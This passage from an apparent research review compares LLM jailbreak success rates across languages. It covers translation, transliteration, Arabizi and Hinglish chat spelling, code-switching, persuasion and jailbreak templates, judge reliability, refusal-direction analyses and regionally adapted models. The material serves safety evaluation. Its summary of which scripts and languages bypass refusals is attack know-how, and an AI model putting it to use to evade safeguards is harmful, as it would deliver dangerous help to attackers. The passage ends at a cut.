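Some of the figures on judges above come from a joint test by government AI safety institutes, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore led the test, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They reported the results for models A and B without revealing which is which.

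The full set had 699 prompts per language, although some languages were tested with only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking". The jailbreaking prompts were mostly direct prompt injections, such as attempts to make the model reveal a password it was told to keep secret. People in the participating institutes labelled every answer as acceptable or not, and their labels overrode the model judge's.

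On average, 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. The share of unacceptable answers is not quite an attack success rate, because it includes answers that were safe but irrelevant, and some of the prompts were harmless. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The gap was not confined to low-resource languages, since Mandarin and Japanese fell behind English, as Swahili did.

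French was within about one point of English overall, but both models did 8 to 10 points better in English on the jailbreaking prompts and 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions. On privacy in general, the share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 points below the best other language for model A and 14 points below for model B.

The models were weakest against jailbreaking in every language, and this category also showed the clearest gaps between languages. The Japanese team reports that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team found 98 cases in which the attack worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English, a difference far too large to be chance. These rates probably overstate the danger in a real product,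 because the testers put the operator's instructions and the attacker's text into a single message, where nothing formally marked which ranked higher.

Models did not always answer in the language under test. One model replied in English to 62% of the Japanese prompts in the main set, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. Scores for these languages therefore partly reflect how the models behave when they write in English. The scores may also leave out risks to users who need an answer in their own language, or overstate how useful a harmful answer would be to them.

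Some Farsi answers fail in a milder way that a yes-or-no label can miss. Only 21 of 496 cases had an acceptable English answer and an unacceptable Farsi one, but acceptable Farsi answers were often less firm than the English ones. When a user wanted to deny girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi one disagreed only mildly, saying girls could benefit from school.

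The Japanese team would have reported much lower rates of unacceptable answers if it had relied on the model judge alone. For one model, people marked 81 of 400 answers unacceptable (about 20%), while the judge marked 41 (about 10%). For the other, people marked 30 (about 8%) and the judge marked 11 (about 3%). The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which probably increased agreement between them and the judge.

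In every non-English language that had jailbreaking prompts, people and the judge disagreed most about that category, so the judge was least reliable in the category where the models were weakest. In English, they disagreed most about privacy. Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with each other about borderline answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

The institutes describe the results as only indicative because their main aim was to improve the method. They ran most tests once, had few annotators per language, and finished in early 2025 using models that are now old. The exercise is valuable for its human labels, which are rare for languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

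### Model rankings in English and Spanish

A buyer choosing between models might not care about exact rates if the safest model in English is also the safest in other languages. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for US English and Mexican Spanish. They all work at Appen, a company that supplies human-labelled data for AI.

The study used 363 scenarios that 26 experienced testers had written in English, most with some kind of jailbreak wording. Each scenario had a text version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated the prompts into Spanish, and a third checked the translations. Nine people rated each English answer, and nine others rated each Spanish answer, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the percentage of the 52,272 ratings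 that were above 1, which the study defines as the attack success rate.

| Model | English, text | Spanish, text | English, with image | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 36.4 | 31.9 | 34.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 33.3 | 45.5 | 30.7 |

Pixtral Large, from the French company Mistral, was by far the easiest model to attack in English, but Qwen Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the easiest in Spanish. Claude and GPT-5 were the hardest to attack, with Claude clearly ahead in English but not ahead at all in Spanish.

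Different people rated the two languages, so the average may have been lower in Spanish because the Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient. Leniency explains the change of order less convincingly, since it should lower every model's rate, and Qwen Omni's rose. The order of the two weakest models also changed when Ford and colleagues analysed the full five-point ratings. They acknowledge that some of the jailbreaks may also have lost their persuasive force in translation.

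The rates are high partly because the definition of success is loose. A single rating of "mildly harmful" raised the rate, even if the other eight raters saw no harm in the answer. The scenario also affected the outcome more than the model did, so a different set of 363 scenarios might well give different rates.

Ford and colleagues report that attacks on three of the four model families have become less successful since the previous generation. For Pixtral, for example, they report that the rate fell from 62.4% to 41.2%. But the earlier figure is for English only, while the later one includes the lower Spanish rates. In English alone, the rate fell to 50.5%. For OpenAI's models, the English rate fell from 19.2% to 18.1%, not to 14.7% as reported.

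Two languages with plenty of data were enough to change how these models ranked. Neuwinger and colleagues likewise concluded from their MSafeTemp tests of open models that results in English do not predict results in other languages.

### Developers' figures and industry recommendations

Independent tests lag behind new releases. The studies in this section include tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Gemini 3 Flash. They give no success rates in any language for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest models available in late 2026.

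Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it, so their own reports could fill this gap. One example is Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, which used plainly harmful requests in seven languages. The result is hard to compare with the rates above because such requests are a weaker test than the scenarios in the Appen study or the conversations that Marx and Dunaiski used, and because developers usually keep their test sets private.

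In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published recommendations that would make such figures more informative. They concern help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most apply equally to milder harms. The Forum recommends that developers report results by language, type of harm and method of attack rather than as a single overall score, and that they state how often raters disagreed. It also recommends checking a model judge separately in each language before relying on it, which would have exposed the problem in Japanese.

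No developer can test thousands of languages thoroughly, so the brief suggests three levels of coverage. A few priority languages, chosen by number of speakers and where likely attackers are, would get full testing. A second group would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum standard of safety. For jailbreaks, the brief recommends covering more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can pick any language.

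The Forum also wants native speakers to write the attacks, and developers to test the bare model and the finished product separately. For the most dangerous subjects, it recommends measuring how much an answer adds to what the user could find through web searches in the same language. This baseline makes sense for someone who reads only that language, but the English-language web is a fairer baseline for an attacker who translates everything from English, and the model may add much less to it.

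It also warns that translated results become unreliable if the English prompts behind the test are in a model's training data. This matters for the reruns of MultiJail, since both AdvBench and MultiJail have been public since 2023. A newer model may refuse those particular requests because it has seen them before, and a low rate on them would then be weak evidence of how it treats a new request in the same language.

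## How script, language mixing and jailbreak wording change the rate, and why

Besides translating a request, an attacker can type it in a different script, mix two languages in a sentence, spell words as they sound or add jailbreak wording in any language. Many people already write in the first three ways, for example by typing Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters on their phones. These choices can change the attack success rate more than the language itself does. They also help explain why rates differ between languages, because they change the form of a request while leaving its meaning roughly intact.

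### Four versions of the same request

Minionese, the 18-language test set introduced above, compares several such changes. Ifebi and colleagues paired each of its 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length. For example, they paired a request for a letter inciting violence with a request for a letter encouraging peace. They sorted the languages into four tiers by amount of training data, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French in tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in tier 4. They tested four versions of every prompt on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

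| Version | Description | Selected success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The whole prompt in the target language | Llama: about 8% on average in tier 1, nearly 80% in tier 4 |
| Round-trip translation | Translated, returned to English and translated again | Aya in Korean: 51%, against 14% for a single translation |
| Code-switching | The harmful part in the target language, the rest in English | Llama: 82% in Yoruba, 46% in Guaraní |
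| Transliteration | The translated prompt in a different script | Llama: 99% in Korean, 97% in Chinese |

With plain translation, attacks succeeded more often against all three models in languages with less training data. The average success rate in tier 4 was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya. Individual languages often differ from their tier's average, though. Swahili, in tier 3, had a rate of 96% for Qwen and 95% for Aya, far above either model's tier 4 average.

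Ifebi and colleagues also report a sharp drop in refusals between tiers 2 and 3. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the tier 2 combinations of language and version, but in only 31% of those in tier 3, and the other two models showed similar drops. Each of these tiers has only four languages, and so 16 combinations, so the drop may depend on which languages happened to be in each tier.

Transliteration into Latin letters had the most extreme results. On Llama, it succeeded almost every time in Korean, Chinese and Hindi, but almost never in several languages that normally use Latin letters. The paper concludes that the effect depends on a language's script, but a fault in the conversion or the scoring seems a more likely explanation for the low rates than a real safety effect. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so transliteration should change little except accents. Yet Qwen's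 rate fell from 75% to zero in Yoruba and from 90% to zero in Scottish Gaelic. The paper also puts these two results 38 and 44 points below English, but if both rates were zero, they would be the same distance below English.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

Minionese counts any coherent non-refusal as a success. Its coherence check removed very short answers and answers in an unexpected language, and almost every answer passed. Ifebi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the rates reflect real safety failures, but an answer that only translated the request into English would also pass.

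Earlier work on Arabic shows how common such answers can be. In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) put 520 AdvBench requests to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in several written forms. These included the accented Latin transliteration that learners of Arabic use, and Arabizi, a chat spelling in Latin letters, often with digits for sounds that English lacks. They classified the answers by hand. The table gives GPT-4's results as percentages of all answers.

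| Form of the prompt | Refused | Only translated or misunderstood | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Transliteration | 35.8 | 52.1 | 12.1 |
| Arabizi without digits | 32.3 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| Arabizi with digits | 17.1 | 79.4 | 3.5 |

If every non-refusal counted as a success, Arabizi with digits would be the most effective form against GPT-4, at 83%. But GPT-4 usually misunderstood it, and so gave unsafe answers barely more often than it did to ordinary Arabic. Transliteration raised the unsafe rate almost fivefold, to 12%, though counting non-refusals would have put it at 64%. Claude 3 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of requests in every form.

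Both models are old, but they were far more capable than the small ones in Minionese. The 99% rate for transliterated Korean is therefore an upper limit on the share of harmful answers, and the true share could be much lower.

The results for code-switching have a similar weakness. Ifebi and colleagues found that its success varied less between tiers than translation's did, and suggest that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies the language it is reading. The scoring rule allows a simpler explanation. If a model cannot read the Guaraní words that make a request harmful, what remains is a harmless English sentence with a gap in it, which the model has no reason to refuse.

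Minionese's main finding about refusal still holds, because its rule measures refusal, and two other studies support it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the same models with the same classifier on 572 requests. In Yoruba, Qwen complied with 74.0% and Llama with 82.9%, compared with 75% and 100% in Minionese. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) used a different judge and 23 languages. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they still distinguished between the two kinds of request.

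### Hinglish and chat spelling

A model's failure to understand the request cannot explain every result for informal writing. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested 460 requests in English, in Hinglish (Hindi and English mixed, in Latin letters) and in Hinglish with the phonetic spelling common in text messages. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether it addressed the request. The last column gives the share of non-refusals that addressed the request.

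| Model | English | Hinglish | Hinglish in chat spelling | Relevant answers in chat spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama interpreted the chat spelling almost perfectly and became much easier to attack. Gemma and Mistral interpreted it less accurately, and attacks on them succeeded slightly less often with it than with ordinary Hinglish. Aswal and Jaiswal first turned every request into a hypothetical scenario, so the English rates are not for plain requests. GPT-4o mini also judged some of its own answers, although its scores agreed well with human annotators' scores on two samples.

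Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, a newer system based on Gemini 3 Pro, produced harmful images more often from Hinglish than from English, and even more often when the Hinglish was in chat spelling.

Adding a known jailbreak to requests written in chat spelling made them less effective against the better-defended models. With any of four jailbreaks added, the success rate fell from 50% to at most 18% for GPT-4o mini and from 63% to at most 21% for Llama. Developers have probably trained these models to refuse familiar jailbreak wording, so adding it triggers refusals that chat spelling alone had avoided. The rates for Gemma and Mistral, which had much weaker defences, rose to between 80% and 98%.

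### How jailbreaks change the order of languages

Jailbreak wording can also reverse which languages are safest. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages with two types of jailbreak. One restates the request as a logical formula, and the other surrounds it with rules and adversarial text that earlier researchers optimised against GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged the answers in their original language. The table shows success rates on 200 HarmBench requests, averaged over the six models.

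| Languages | Plain request | Logical formula | Rules and adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| High-resource (English, Spanish, German, Chinese) | 8.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Turkish, Korean) | 16.0% | 51.4% | 66.3% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu) | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.5% |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 29.0% | 54.2% |

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their results clearly support the first claim, but they support the second only for the logical-formula jailbreak, which a model has to understand well before it can give a harmful answer. With the other jailbreak, low-resource languages had slightly higher attack success rates on average than high-resource ones, although Telugu had the lowest rate of all.

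That average combines two opposite patterns. Against the smaller models, rules and adversarial text worked better in English. The rate was 99.0% in English and 58.0% in Telugu for Qwen2.5 7B, and 94.5% and 60.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Against the stronger models, the same jailbreak often worked better in other languages. The rate was 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali for GPT-4o, 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili for Claude Sonnet 4, and 47.5% in English and 92.0% in Turkish for the larger Llama model. A likely reason is that the stronger models understood the jailbreak in all these languages but had learned to resist it mainly in English. The smaller models had little resistance in any language, so their rates depended more on how well they understood the jailbreak.

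Atil and colleagues report only the share of unsafe answers, so we can't tell how much of the fall in Telugu comes from garbled answers. Models could be refusing the jailbreaks or failing to understand them.

#### Persuasion in Indian languages

*IndicSafeEval* tested ordinary persuasion instead of technical tricks. It rewrote 300 harmful requests using six persuasive strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and machine-translated them into four Indian languages. It then tried them on five open models and counted an attack as successful if Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answer 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm. The average success rate was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi.

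Hindi's lead comes from a single model, Nanda, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English. Nanda's rate was 68.3% in Hindi but only 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Across the other four models, Bengali had the highest average of the Indian languages (76.3%), Marathi averaged 73.8% and Hindi 73.5%, and Punjabi was still the lowest (67.5%).

Persuasive wording raised the attack success rate in the Indian languages by an average of 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 31.6 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with the same requests in plain wording. The increase was only 11.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, because it already complied with many of the plain requests.

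The low Punjabi rate probably reflects the model's weak Punjabi writing more than good safety training. In a test of 180 Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the success rate was 68.9% when the model chose its response language and 82.2% when it had to answer in English. The model therefore understood many requests even though its Punjabi answers to them did not count as successful attacks. Part of the difference could come from the judge, which may detect harmful detail more easily in English.

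Fluency does not always raise the attack success rate. On requests about physical harm, GPT-4o mini had its lowest rate in Hindi (34.8%), compared with 52.2% in Punjabi and 52.7% in Bengali. As in the tests by Atil and colleagues, a more capable model was harder to attack in the language with the most data.

#### Tricks and everyday harms

Shukla and colleagues built the CompositeHarm set, which contains 140 prompts with deceptive wording and 140 about everyday harms such as fraud. They tested three open models and asked a judge whether the model had refused and, separately, whether the answer was harmful.

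| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The last column assumes that no answer was both a refusal and harmful. About half the answers or more were neither refusals nor harmful, including evasive and irrelevant ones. Minionese's rule would count all of these as successful attacks, raising the English rate from 4.7% to about 61%. Shukla and colleagues suggest that the share of such answers is much smaller in English than in the Indian languages, but their figures put English level with Gujarati.

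They also report that translation raised success rates more for the deceptive prompts than for the prompts about everyday harms, and conclude that safety training depends heavily on English sentence structure. The evidence for this is weak, because they give no separate rates for the two halves of the set and say elsewhere that the everyday prompts mostly led to invented or irrelevant answers. The everyday prompts come from MM-SafetyBench, whose requests accompany pictures, so many may make little sense as text alone.

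### When part of the request is a picture

The effect of language also depends on whether the harmful content is in the text or in an accompanying image. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on *Lingua-SafetyBench*, their set of 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. About half the pairs combine harmful text with a harmless picture, while in the rest most of the harmful meaning is in the picture, which may show a scene, written words or both.

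| Where the harm is | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| In the image | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| In the text | 44.1% | 47.9% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the reversal to comprehension. When the harm is in a picture, a model has to work out the picture's harmful meaning and connect it with the question, which it does better in English and Chinese. When the text states the harm openly, it is easier to understand, so weaker safety training in the other languages matters more.

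Both differences are small, and individual models varied. Gemma 3 was easier to attack in English and Chinese than in the eight other languages even when the harm was in the text (36.4% against 29.2%). The comparison is also little evidence about low-resource languages, because the eight others include French, German, Spanish and Japanese.

Across three generations of Qwen models, the success rate when the harm was in the text fell from 67.8% for Qwen2-VL to 49.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 23.8% for Qwen3-VL in English and Chinese. In the other eight languages it fell less, from 70.3% to 56.6% and then 35.7%, so the gap grew from 2.5 to 11.9 percentage points. When the harm was in the image, Qwen3-VL was the only model family that was easier to attack in the other eight languages than in English and Chinese. The comprehension explanation predicts this as models get better at connecting pictures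 with text in more languages.

### A shared refusal direction

Researchers can also look inside open models for the cause of these differences. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

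The result is a direction from "harmless" to "harmful" that strongly influences whether the model refuses. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, showed that the directions from 14 languages were nearly parallel at the layer that mattered most for refusal. Experiments confirmed that the English direction also affects refusal in the other languages, so the similarity is more than a coincidence.

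The refusal mechanism that models learn mostly from English is also present when they read Thai or Yoruba, so they don't seem to learn refusal separately for each language. Something must therefore stop harmful prompts in some languages from triggering that mechanism.

Wang and colleagues think that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let *a* be its average distance from other prompts of the same kind and *b* its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is

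(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the overall score is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 for two tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. English had the highest score in each of the three models they examined. In Llama 3.1, for example, it scored 0.50 and German only 0.22.

Yoruba had a silhouette score of 0.32 in Llama, higher than German's, even though Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5 showed the same reversal. The score therefore does not explain the clearest safety gap in the study. The paper attributes the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that form a compact group but sit close to the harmless ones. This is possible, but if so, the score does not reliably predict whether a model will refuse.

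### Harm that a model represents but does not refuse

A better explanation may be that the model represents a request as harmful, but too weakly to refuse it. Aziz and colleagues tested this by calculating a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, in the same way as the refusal direction above. They then gave each prompt a harmfulness score, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

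The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score separates harmful from harmless prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which a model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. The model therefore contained the information that these requests were harmful.

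Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. They still scored higher than harmless prompts in the same language, but fewer reached the range in which the model usually refuses.

Ifebi and colleagues found similar evidence with a stricter comparison. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions, so differences in subject or style could make them easy to tell apart from harmful ones. In Minionese, each harmful prompt differs from its harmless twin by only a few words. For tiers 1 to 3, a simple classifier trained on the activations still separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse.

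The two studies differ on the lowest-resource languages. In Minionese, the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the later layers, which suggests that those layers no longer represented the harm. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Yoruba prompts could still be separated from harmless ones at well above chance. Both results could be correct, because Aziz and colleagues examined only one middle layer per model and used harmless prompts that were easier to tell apart from the harmful ones.

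Ifebi and colleagues also compared the directions that carry information about harm in each language with those in English. They measured the smallest angle between the two sets, where 0° means they share a direction and 90° means they don't overlap at all. The angle was 40° to 65° for tier 1 and 85° to 90° for tier 4. They infer that harmful content in tier 4 languages barely reaches the part of the model that triggers refusal. But small sets of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so noisy estimates of the directions would give the same result.

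Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in two of the three models, Aya and Llama (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68), but with a stronger one in Qwen (0.53). The paper describes its evidence as correlational. The silhouette scores, AUCs and angles in these studies all come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and outside researchers cannot run the same tests on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

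### Weighing the explanations

Scarce safety data is the best explanation for the gap on plain translated requests. Shen and colleagues found that the gap was small before safety training and large after it, which is hard to explain by translation or comprehension alone. The low harmfulness scores suggest that safety training in English carries over to other languages, but only partly. The total amount of text in a language predicts this effect only roughly. Llama 3.1 complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, one of the best-resourced languages, and 9.1% in Polish, according to Wang and colleagues. Developers rarely publish how much safety data they use in each language, so outsiders cannot test the explanation directly.

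Weak comprehension mostly lowers the rate of harmful answers. It explains why complicated jailbreaks failed in Telugu and why Arabizi with digits failed, and probably explains part of the low rate in Punjabi. It can also make a model miss the harm in a request, but an answer to a misunderstood request is seldom useful to an attacker. It cannot explain the Hinglish results, where answers were both relevant and harmful, or why Zhang and colleagues found many models most vulnerable in English even though they understood the other languages.

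Tokenisation is the most plausible cause of the extra effect of chat spelling. A tokeniser splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that a model reads, and it breaks unfamiliar spellings into fragments. Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each token contributed to a refusal in Llama 3 and found that sensitive words contributed strongly in English and ordinary Hinglish, but much less when chat spelling had broken them up. They chose prompts on which chat spelling had worked and ordinary Hinglish mostly had not, so their result doesn't show how common this is.

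Harmful prompts remain partly recognisable inside the model even when their words are fragmented. A classifier trained to recognise harmful English prompts from Llama's activations was about 99% accurate on chat-spelled Hinglish in layers 7 to 17, but its accuracy fell to chance by layer 24. This again suggests that the model encodes the harm but doesn't use that information to refuse. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the classifier may have relied partly on subject matter.

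Translation errors can raise or lower the attack success rate. In Minionese, round-trip translation raised it by more than 30 points in the two most extreme cases, Korean on Aya and Hindi on Llama, but overall, round-trip and single translation had similar rates. Poor machine translation may have lowered the rates in the Zulu and Xhosa conversations from *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, while Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality mattered little for single requests translated by native speakers. Bad translation is therefore a serious concern for individual test sets, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between English and other languages in general.

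Judge errors can distort any of these success rates, but the choice of what to count matters even more. For transliterated Arabic, it changes the rate from 12% to 64%. The internal evidence is less affected, because AUC depends on whether the prompt was harmful, not on how the answer was judged. The refusal judge used by Aziz and colleagues matched human judgments on 92.5% of 600 audited answers, and it wrongly reported refusals more often than it missed them. Those errors cannot account for a 44-point fall in refusal unless they were concentrated in high-resource languages.

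## Models built for one language or region

Companies and public institutions outside the United States have built their own language models, partly because the best-known models are trained mostly on English. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, call a model "sovereign" if a domestic institution develops it largely on local data and presents it as a national alternative to English-centred models. They warn that developers who concentrate on local culture may neglect safety.

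### Two ways to build one

A developer can train a model from scratch on data that includes a lot of text in the target language, as the Saudi data authority did with a 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM. Such a model learns to refuse only what the developer's own fine-tuning covers, and safety data in that language may be scarce.

Developers can save money by taking an open model trained mostly on English and training it further on text in the target language. The Thai model Typhoon and a Nordic model from the research centre AI Sweden both began as Meta's Llama 3. The raw pre-trained version of a model rarely refuses harmful requests. If developers start from the chat version instead, it has already learned to refuse them, mostly in English, but further training can weaken those refusals.

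Developers can add safety training at the end of either route. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or AI Sweden's earlier work. The developers of Fanar, a Qatari model, fine-tuned it in several rounds and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. According to *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), this training does not explicitly target harms specific to Arabic, and Arabic models still get most of their safety behaviour from English-centred practice.

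Comparing a model with the one it came from is the clearest way to measure how much adaptation weakens its resistance to attacks. Chae and colleagues put ten harmful requests into 75 known jailbreak templates, which gave 750 answers per model. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 15.6% of the time, and attacks on Typhoon and the Nordic model succeeded two to three times as often. Ten requests are a small sample, and a single rate per model does not show whether the increase was greater in Thai or Swedish than in English.

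Adapting a model to a region's languages does not always make it less safe. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compared the SEA-LION models, which developers in Singapore adapted for Southeast Asian languages, with their base models. In scenarios about local culture, the adapted models gave safe answers more often and were also more responsive.

### Eight European-language models under attack in thirteen languages

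The most detailed test of specialised models is a Brazilian study, *Além da Distância Linguística* (2026), in which Silva and Westphall tested two models each for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish and Bulgarian. Before looking at the results, they labelled one model in each pair "weak" (older, or with little documented safety training) and the other "strong". Seven of the eight models have 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. The eighth, Sabiá-3, is available only through its developer's online service, and its size is not public.

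They translated about 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set into the attack languages with Meta's NLLB-200 model. They call these attacks jailbreaks, but they varied only the language of the request. Each model answered each request once, at temperature zero. They translated the answers into English, and a language model scored them with the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Other languages" covers the twelve besides the model's own, and the last column is the average StrongREJECT score in those twelve, from 0 to 1.

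| Model | Own language | Other languages | English | Swahili | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Portuguese* | | | | | |
| Sagui-7B (weak) | 92.0 | 60.4 | 98 | 9 | 0.377 |
| Sabiá-3 (strong) | 5.4 | 8.2 | 1 | 36 | 0.049 |
| *Italian* | | | | | |
| LLaMAntino-2 (weak) | 67.1 | 49.6 | 65 | 3 | 0.259 |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA (strong) | 8.3 | 10.6 | 1 | 41 | 0.070 |
| *Swedish* | | | | | |
| GPT-SW3 (weak) | 59.4 | 24.0 | 73 | 3 | 0.132 |
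| AI Sweden Llama-3 (strong) | 72.6 | 33.4 | 72 | 9 | 0.194 |
| *Bulgarian* | | | | | |
| BgGPT-7B (weak) | 90.4 | 73.3 | 94 | 13 | 0.511 |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2 (strong) | 9.0 | 10.8 | 11 | 18 | 0.077 |

Sagui answered nearly every harmful request in Portuguese, so an attacker would gain little by translating them. Most of the differences in the table are between models rather than between languages. In three of the four pairs, the strong model's attack success rate in its own language was roughly a tenth of the weak model's or less. The rate fell from 90.4% for the older BgGPT model to 9.0% for the newer one, and both come from the same Bulgarian institute.

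The Swedish pair is the exception. AI Sweden's model complied with 72% of requests even in English, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, which Silva and Westphall tested as a reference, complied with only 3%. AI Sweden's model and the Italian ANITA model both derive from Llama 3, yet ANITA complied with 1% in English. The two developers may have started from different versions of Llama 3, one with safety training and one without, or ANITA's later DPO training may explain the difference. The models within each pair also differ in several ways, so the study cannot show which training step made a model safe.

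### Why linguistic distance did not predict success

Silva and Westphall expected attacks to succeed more often the further the attack language was from the model's own. They measured distance with URIEL+, a database that compares languages by their recorded features. They also expected attacks to succeed less often in languages a model handled well. For this they used a reading-comprehension test, giving equal weight to a model's accuracy and to how consistent its answers were with those in its own language. They then fitted a regression of this form:

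log-odds of success = level for the model + β₁ × distance + β₂ × proficiency + effects of the request and the attack language

They hypothesized that the odds of success would rise with distance (a positive β₁) and fall with proficiency (a negative β₂), but found the opposite. An increase of one standard deviation in distance multiplied the odds by 0.89, and the same increase in proficiency multiplied them by 3.11.

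The correlations for individual models suggest why. In the five models that were easy to attack, attack success fell with distance and rose with proficiency. In the three safer models (Sabiá-3, ANITA and BgGPT-Gemma-2), both signs were reversed, though some of the correlations were close to zero. As with the jailbreaks that Atil and colleagues tested, attack success seems to depend on comprehension in weakly defended models and on gaps in refusal training in the others. Pooling all eight models hides both patterns, and the five vulnerable models dominate the pooled result. Each correlation is uncertain because it covers only thirteen languages, but the signs separate the safer models from the vulnerable ones without exception.

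The distance measure may also be poorly suited to this purpose. In URIEL+, Swahili is closer to Portuguese (0.48) than Norwegian is (0.53), and Finnish is almost as close to Swedish as Norwegian is, although Finnish and Swedish are unrelated. A measure based on how much text languages share in training might have worked better.

Tokenisation explains little of the result. GPT-SW3 uses more than three times as many tokens for a request in Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian or Ukrainian as for the same request in Swedish, and attacks in those four languages succeeded at most 5% of the time. But β₁ was still negative after Silva and Westphall controlled for the number of tokens.

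### The Swahili reversal

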